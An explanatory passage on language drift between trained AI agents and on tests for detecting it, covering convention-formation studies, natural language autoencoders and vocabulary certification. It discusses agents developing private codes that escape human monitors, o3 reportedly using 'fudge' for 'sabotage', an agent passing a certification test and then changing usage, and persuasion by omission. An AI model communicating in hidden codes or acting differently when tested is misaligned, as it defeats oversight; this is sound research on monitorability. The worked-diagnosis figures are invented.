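Brennan reports that people often adopt the terms of a computer system they are talking to. Someone who has worked with an agent for weeks may therefore understand it better than someone who reads one message, so a test that uses only experienced users could miss a convention that would confuse new users.

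### Training models to form conventions

Language models do not usually shorten their descriptions in this way. Two studies from 2025 trained them to do it, aiming to make them easier to talk to.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) takes its examples from 2,000 television scripts. A program found places where a character mentioned something and later referred to it in fewer words, and the model learned to prefer the shorter wording for the later mention. The model also learned from about 10,000 examples in which the short form was wrong because the thing had not been mentioned before. Without these examples, a model might learn to use short forms even when the listener doesn't know what they refer to.

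The models played a word game in which the speaker had to describe one of four everyday items without naming it, and each item came up six times. Over the game, messages from the trained version of Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model, shrank by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama shrank by 14%, while the listener's accuracy improved. Human speakers' messages ended at 17.3 characters, but that figure excludes about a third of the participants, who kept changing their wording, in some cases because they thought they were supposed to.

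The most common way to shorten a message was to drop a phrase and keep the rest, which accounted for 62% of the trained Gemma model's changes and 66% of people's. Another was to rephrase, as when "the mattress that is filled with liquid" became "the liquid-filled mattress". In these cases, the words kept their ordinary meanings. But the listener was GPT-4o-mini, so the game does not directly show how well people would understand these models' messages. Hua and colleagues justify the choice with a pilot study in which the machine listener performed about as well as people.

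Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did test their models with people. For training, they simulated games between a speaker and a listener, both based on Gemma, with four pictures and 20 rounds per game. In each round, the speaker wrote four descriptions of the target and the listener made a guess from each. Training then raised the probability of the shortest description that led to a correct guess, relative to descriptions that were longer or had failed. Only the speaker learned from these comparisons. The listener had been trained separately beforehand and stayed fixed.

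| Pictures | Change in message length over a game | Change in success over a game |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | −41% | +16% |
| Tangrams | −29% | +27% |

These results come from games with human listeners, 65 for the photographs and 60 for the tangrams, before exclusions. By the last time a picture came up, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only for success. The speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over a game. Training only for brevity reduced a machine listener's accuracy almost to chance.

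In one game, the speaker stopped mentioning the kites in a photograph because another photograph also had kites. In another, the speaker described a tangram as having a triangular tail and later left out the tail. Both shorter descriptions are private in a limited sense, since they work partly because the listener has seen the longer ones. The listeners had followed each game from the beginning, so they had that context.

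Whether a shortened message is a useful convention or pragmatic drift depends mainly on who is supposed to read it. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of directing a visitor to the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building and, on the next visit, just to "the patio". That visitor can follow the short version, but a stranger can't. If two agents shorten their messages until only they can follow them, that is fine as long as nobody else needs to, but it is drift if a person is supposed to read the messages to check what the agents are doing.

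By this standard, the "Mike has a hat" round is a failure, because Lazaridou and colleagues wanted a speaker that people could understand. The difference in training also helps explain the difference in results. The speaker that used the hat caption was trained jointly with its listener, while the speaker of Vaduguru and colleagues had a fixed listener and built its short names out of descriptions that the listener had already received.

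Success rates are a good test of understanding only when the speaker and the reader want the same outcome. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to be brief and successful might persuade someone to buy a product by leaving out something important about it. The sale would count as a success, and everything the model said could be true and easy to follow, but the buyer would have reasonably assumed that nothing important had been left out.

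## How can one tell which kind of drift an agent shows?

A speaker that does better with its training partner than with people may have lost its grammar, changed what its words mean or learned a private way of choosing among true sentences. It may also have none of these faults, if the partner is better at the task than people are. To find the cause, researchers can change one thing at a time and see whether success falls. They can reword the message, make one claim in it false, replace the listener or ask a person.

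### Four tests

In a rewriting test, someone outside the pair rewords the message without changing its meaning, and the original listener acts on the new version. If success falls, the listener was probably responding to the particular words rather than their English meaning. In the translation game, an Agent B that had learned to treat "punk" as meaning "child" might well fail if the message said "young hooligan" instead. But success can also fall because the rewriter left out a detail, or because the listener does badly with any unfamiliar style. People could find a missing detail by comparing the two versions. Rewording ordinary human captions in the same way would show how much success falls when the words have no private meaning.

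Rewriting an agent's messages can fail to reveal pragmatic drift. "Mike has a hat" and "Mike is wearing a hat" report the same fact, so if the speaker mentions the hat to signal that the picture is dark, the signal survives the rewording.

In a single-claim test, the researcher makes one claim in the message false but keeps the sentence fluent, for example by changing "hat" to "ball". If success falls, the listener was probably using that part of the message, though not necessarily in its ordinary sense. A listener that takes "punk" to mean "child" would also be misled by a change from "punk" to "dog". Success may also fall just because the new word is less familiar to the listener. If success doesn't fall, the other details may have been enough. A useful control changes the same number of words but keeps the claim true.

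Replacing the listener tests whether the messages work for anyone except the training partner. In the clearest case, the ShapeWorld speaker's success fell from 94% to 36% with a held-out listener. A fall can also mean that the new listener is worse at the game, which researchers can check by giving both listeners human messages. If success doesn't fall, the new listener may share the old one's quirks, especially if both started from the same model.

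When the messages are meant for people, the most direct test is to have a person read them and pick the target picture. But a low success rate has many possible causes, including careless readers, poor pictures and missing context from earlier rounds. A high rate doesn't prove that the language is intact, because readers are good at guessing what a broken sentence was supposed to mean. It is more informative to ask readers separately whether the message is grammatical, whether it is true of the target, and which picture it suggests when the distractor is also visible.

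### Describing a model's activations in English

Researchers have recently tried versions of most of these tests on natural language autoencoders. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models at the AI company Anthropic to put these activations into words. In each pair, the verbalizer writes an English description of an activation from the model under study, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

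Together they minimise the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-A(m)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $m$ is the description, $V$ is the verbalizer and $A$ is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a smaller error earning a higher reward, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training. The verbalizer is therefore a speaker and the reconstructor a joint listener, as in the translation game. The error would be just as low if $m$ were gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode.

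Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly.

Drift would matter here because people read the descriptions to find out what a model represents internally but leaves out of its output. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic used them to look for signs that the model represented its situation as a possible test when its output did not mention one.

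### Keeping the descriptions readable

In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded by training both models on ordinary English before any reward training. They cut off passages of text at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the information a language model would need at each cut. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this "warm start", the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reward training with a KL penalty then raised this to 60% to 80%.

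*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits the warm start with preventing descriptions that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce such descriptions, though they haven't seen this happen from a warm start.

The quality of the writing still declined steadily during training, because the reconstruction reward did not favour good writing. Part of the decline may have come from the use of a logarithm of the error in the reward. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm gave much better writing at the same level of reconstruction, although training took longer.

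### Rewording the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the drop did not grow during training. Reconstruction worsened much more when they removed contradictory claims or compressed the description to two or three sentences. Both of these rewrites took information out, so a large drop was likely even without a code.

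Translating a message into French replaces nearly every word, which makes it a demanding test of private word meanings. A private meaning can still survive translation, however, because language models often treat a word and its translation alike. A reconstructor that had learned to read "tree" as the ground might read "arbre" the same way.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft dated October 22, ran a similar test on a publicly released pair built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A model that had not trained with the pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reworded the descriptions of 60 conversations. Denamganaï measured the damage as an angle relative to the effect of substituting a description of something else:

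$$\text{damage}=\frac{\text{angle between }A(m')\text{ and }A(m)}{\text{angle between }A(m_{\text{other}})\text{ and }A(m)}$$

Here $m'$ is the reworded description and $m_{\text{other}}$ describes a different conversation. The median damage was 0.021, or 2.1% of the distance to the other description. The reconstructor picked the right activation out of 40 in 91.7% of cases both before and after the rewording. Denamganaï had predicted substantial damage, reasoning that agents trained together develop arbitrary conventions.

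The result is evidence against private word meanings in most of these descriptions. However, about 5% of the rewrites caused damage above 0.25 even though an automatic judge rated them as keeping their meaning, and Denamganaï could not tell from reading them which ones would fail. The rewording also did 0.073 more damage (standard error 0.034) than substitutions of similar size drawn from the verbalizer's own preferred words, so a small part of the pair's usage may be peculiar to it.

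Shuffling individual words caused damage of 0.152, about seven times as much as rewording. Denamganaï takes this to mean that any remaining convention concerns word order. But ordinary English depends on word order too, so even a reconstructor with no private conventions would do worse on scrambled sentences.

The test also can't rule out a code in the choice of facts, because rewording a message keeps its facts. Rewording "Mike has a hat", for example, would not remove its signal. And the rewriter came from the same family of models as the pair, so the test could have missed unusual word meanings shared by the whole family.

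### A different reconstructor

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), researchers score each description with two reconstructors, one that trained with the verbalizer and one that did not. For each, they calculate

$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation and the floor is the similarity one would expect by chance. A score of 0 means no better than chance and a score of 1 means perfect. If the score is high with the training partner and low with the independent reconstructor, the description probably depends on something that only the pair share.

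Denamganaï also discusses a forum post by Audrey Anurin that gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equivalent to roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reward training. A private code could explain this large loss, but so could the fact that the second reconstructor had learned to reproduce the activations of a different model, which may represent the same text differently.

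### Changing a single claim

A description can be in plain English and still be too imprecise for a reader to rely on. Denamganaï therefore tested whether the reconstructor favoured true descriptions over false ones. Each candidate description $c$ received the score

$$\text{score}(c)=\cos(A(c),h)$$

which is high when the reconstructor turns $c$ into something close to the real activation. For each of 40 conversations, the verbalizer's own description competed against eight descriptions of other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons.

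Denamganaï then had the outside model write rivals that differed from the original in one claim. One rival changed a user's question about trademark compliance to one about copyright compliance and left every other word the same. The original beat these rivals only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. This is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, and the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with either no ability or a modest ability to detect the false claim.

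A control suggests that the reconstructor may be slightly sensitive to the changed claims. Denamganaï also replaced single words mechanically, using six methods, without making sure that the replacements made any claim false. The originals won between 48.0% and 50.9% of those comparisons. The false claims were slightly easier to reject than the arbitrary substitutions, although Denamganaï had expected them to be harder.

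The angles help explain why a false claim makes so little difference. Even with the original description, the reconstruction is about 22 degrees from the real activation. Changing one word moves it by only 1.6 degrees, mostly in a direction that leaves it about as far from the target as before. On average, a false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of another conversation.

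One assumption makes the 60.2% hard to interpret. Denamganaï treats the verbalizer's description as the true account, but verbalizers get many details wrong. If the user had not in fact asked about trademarks, the comparison would be between two false claims, and even a perfect judge could only guess. Suppose a reconstructor always preferred a true claim to a false one and guessed when both were false. It would score about 60% if only a fifth of the original claims were true:

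$$0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5=0.6$$

The test would then have measured the verbalizer's accuracy instead of the reconstructor's. The mechanical substitutions are evidence against this generous reading, because some of them must have made true claims false, yet the reconstructor did not favour the original.

Denamganaï uses the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader and argues that it sets an upper limit on how well a person could do, because it trained with the verbalizer and its score uses the real activation, which no person could read. But a person with the conversation in front of them could see immediately whether it was about trademarks or copyright. The cosine score may also discard useful information. A small additional network trained on the reconstructor's output scored 0.903 at telling original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones, where 0.5 is chance, compared with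 0.533 for the cosine. Denamganaï has not yet tried that network on false claims.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is another reason to think the cosine misses something. They took a description of Claude Opus 4.6 partway through a rhyming couplet, when it was apparently planning to end on "rabbit", and replaced the references to a rabbit with references to a mouse. They reconstructed an activation from each version, scaled up the difference and added it to the model's own activation. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Evidently, the reconstructor mapped the changed words to something like their ordinary meanings. However, the edit changed several words at once, and scaling up the difference would have made even a small effect visible.

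Denamganaï's single-author draft covers one released pair, with one random seed. The automatic judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the supposed one-claim rivals, and some of them merely replaced "benefits" with "advantages". The one-claim comparison also left 119 of its 320 places empty. All the changed claims were about the conversation, so the draft leaves open whether descriptions of a model's plans or intentions are any more reliable.

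### False descriptions that still work

Zhang and Turner tested more directly whether successful reconstruction requires true statements. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), they repeated the Anthropic recipe on Qwen2.5-7B but used false summaries written by Claude for the warm start. After reward training, the pair that started from false summaries explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a pair with an ordinary warm start. Another Claude model judged 0.7% of the first pair's claims accurate, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary pair.

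The few accurate parts may have been enough. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else. Zhang and Turner trained a pair using only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, and the pair still explained 67% of the variance.

The falsehoods in the first pair came mostly from the warm start, so they are not evidence of drift. The accuracy of the ordinary pair's claims, however, fell from 21% to 7.6% during reward training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three open models, where invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly constant.

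False claims can become more frequent without semantic drift if the verbalizer guesses at more details while using words in their usual senses. If a passage concerns a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king still helps the reconstructor narrow down the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, though the results were noisy. To establish semantic drift, a researcher would have to show that the same wrong word keeps appearing for the same thing, as "punk" did for a child.

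It helps to test with facts that researchers already know. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays whose writers each have one of nine native languages, so researchers can check any description of a writer's native language against the recorded one.

### Testing one word at a time

Developers may want to know which words two agents understand in the same way when they communicate at work. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, February 2026) describes a procedure for finding out. The paper's term "semantic drift" includes changes caused by software updates or further fine-tuning, as well as those caused by reward.

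The procedure shows both agents the same events, such as social media posts, and asks whether a term like "harmful" applies. Each agent answers yes, no or neutral, and a public record keeps every answer. If both agents give a definite answer on $k$ events and contradict each other on $c$ of them, the observed rate of contradiction is $\hat p=c/k$. The true rate could be higher, so the procedure calculates an upper limit $u$, known as the Wilson bound. It is the largest value that satisfies

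$$u-\hat p=z\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{k}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the observed rate when the true rate is $u$. At 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.645. A term passes if $u$ is below a chosen threshold and the two agents give definite answers on enough of the same events. With a threshold of 5%, a term with no contradictions needs at least 52 comparisons to pass, and a term with one contradiction needs at least 87. For important decisions, the agents may then use only the terms that passed.

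Schoenegger and colleagues simulated pairs of agents with six colour words and a small amount of random error.

| Difference between the agents | Contradictions, all terms | Contradictions, certified terms | Average terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| High | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Restricting the agents to certified terms reduced contradictions by 72% in the moderate-difference runs and by 96% in the high-difference runs. But in 95 of the 100 high-difference runs no term passed, so the agents had no certified terms with which to contradict each other. In the first row, more than a third of the terms failed even though the two agents used them identically, so a failed term does not prove drift.

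Because an agent's use of a term can change after certification, the procedure retests each term on new events and withdraws any that no longer pass. In another simulation, where one agent's usage changed in this way, contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6% without retesting. Retesting brought them back to about 2% by removing the term, but this reduced the average vocabulary from 4.4 terms to 3.5. In a final step, the agent with fewer definite answers on record adopted the other's usage, which raised the average to 4.0.

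They also fine-tuned two copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model to apply content-moderation labels differently. Two of the six labels, "benign" and "sensitive", passed certification, and contradictions fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, a reduction of 51%. This test used only 50 new events. If each label came up once per event, there were at most 100 comparisons on the two certified labels, so 2.6% is at most two contradictions. A reduction is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

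Agreement between agents doesn't show that either of them uses a word as people do. The two agents in the button game that reversed "push red" and "push blue" would agree every time and so pass the test. Schoenegger and colleagues themselves cite a report that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage". Two copies of that model would presumably also agree about "fudge". Retesting can detect a change in one agent, but not if both change in the same way. The procedure would test for human meaning if a person's answers replaced those of one agent.

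The procedure also does little to detect syntactic or pragmatic drift. It tests single terms, so it does not check grammar, and two agents can agree on "high" and "risk" but not on "high-risk". It would certify "hat" if both agents applied the word to the right pictures, even if they used "Mike has a hat" to convey something unrelated to hats. It also relies on honest answers, so an agent that recognised the test could agree during certification and use the term differently afterwards.

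### A worked diagnosis

Suppose three speakers, A, B and C, have each trained with a joint listener in a picture game with one distractor. The figures here are invented. Each represents 400 rounds, so a difference of less than about seven points between two success rates could be chance. People and the held-out listener both succeed about 90% of the time with human captions, so both can play the game well.

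| Invented result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner picks the target | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Held-out listener picks the target | 88% | 61% | 59% |
| People pick the target | 84% | 60% | 61% |
| People call the message grammatical | 11% | 96% | 97% |
| People call it true of the target, ignoring grammar | 92% | 40% | 96% |
| Training partner succeeds after a full rewording | 91% | 64% | 93% |
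| Training partner succeeds after a change to one claim | 66% | 65% | 63% |

The last row is much the same for all three speakers, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. It does show that the partners were using the content of the messages.

Speaker A writes messages like "hat hat Mike red ball ball". People find them ungrammatical but mostly true, and the partner does nearly as well when someone rewrites them as "Mike has a hat and a red ball". The words have kept their ordinary meanings, so this is syntactic drift. The repetitions could still carry extra information, such as how close the ball is. To check, a researcher could delete only the repeated words and see whether the partner's success falls.

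Speaker B writes "the tent is in the tree" when the tent is on the ground. B's grammar is fine, but most of its messages are false, and its partner's success falls sharply when the rewording replaces "tree" with "branches". This suggests semantic drift, though the rewording might have confused the partner for some other reason. A researcher looking through the rounds might notice that B nearly always writes "tree" where a person would write "ground". If replacing "tree" with "ground" raises people's success from 60% to 88%, that is strong evidence that "tree" has taken on a new meaning, because a single consistent substitution would not fix random mistakes.

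Speaker C writes "Mike has a hat". Its messages are grammatical and true and still work when reworded, but people and the held-out listener do badly with them. This pattern points to pragmatic drift, although the partner might instead see the pictures better than people do, or notice small differences between hats. To test this, the researcher could take the rounds in which "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny is smiling" are equally true of both pictures, and swap one sentence for the other. Suppose the partner picks the target in 93% of these rounds with C's own sentence and in only 9% after the swap. The partner must then be treating the choice of sentence as a signal.
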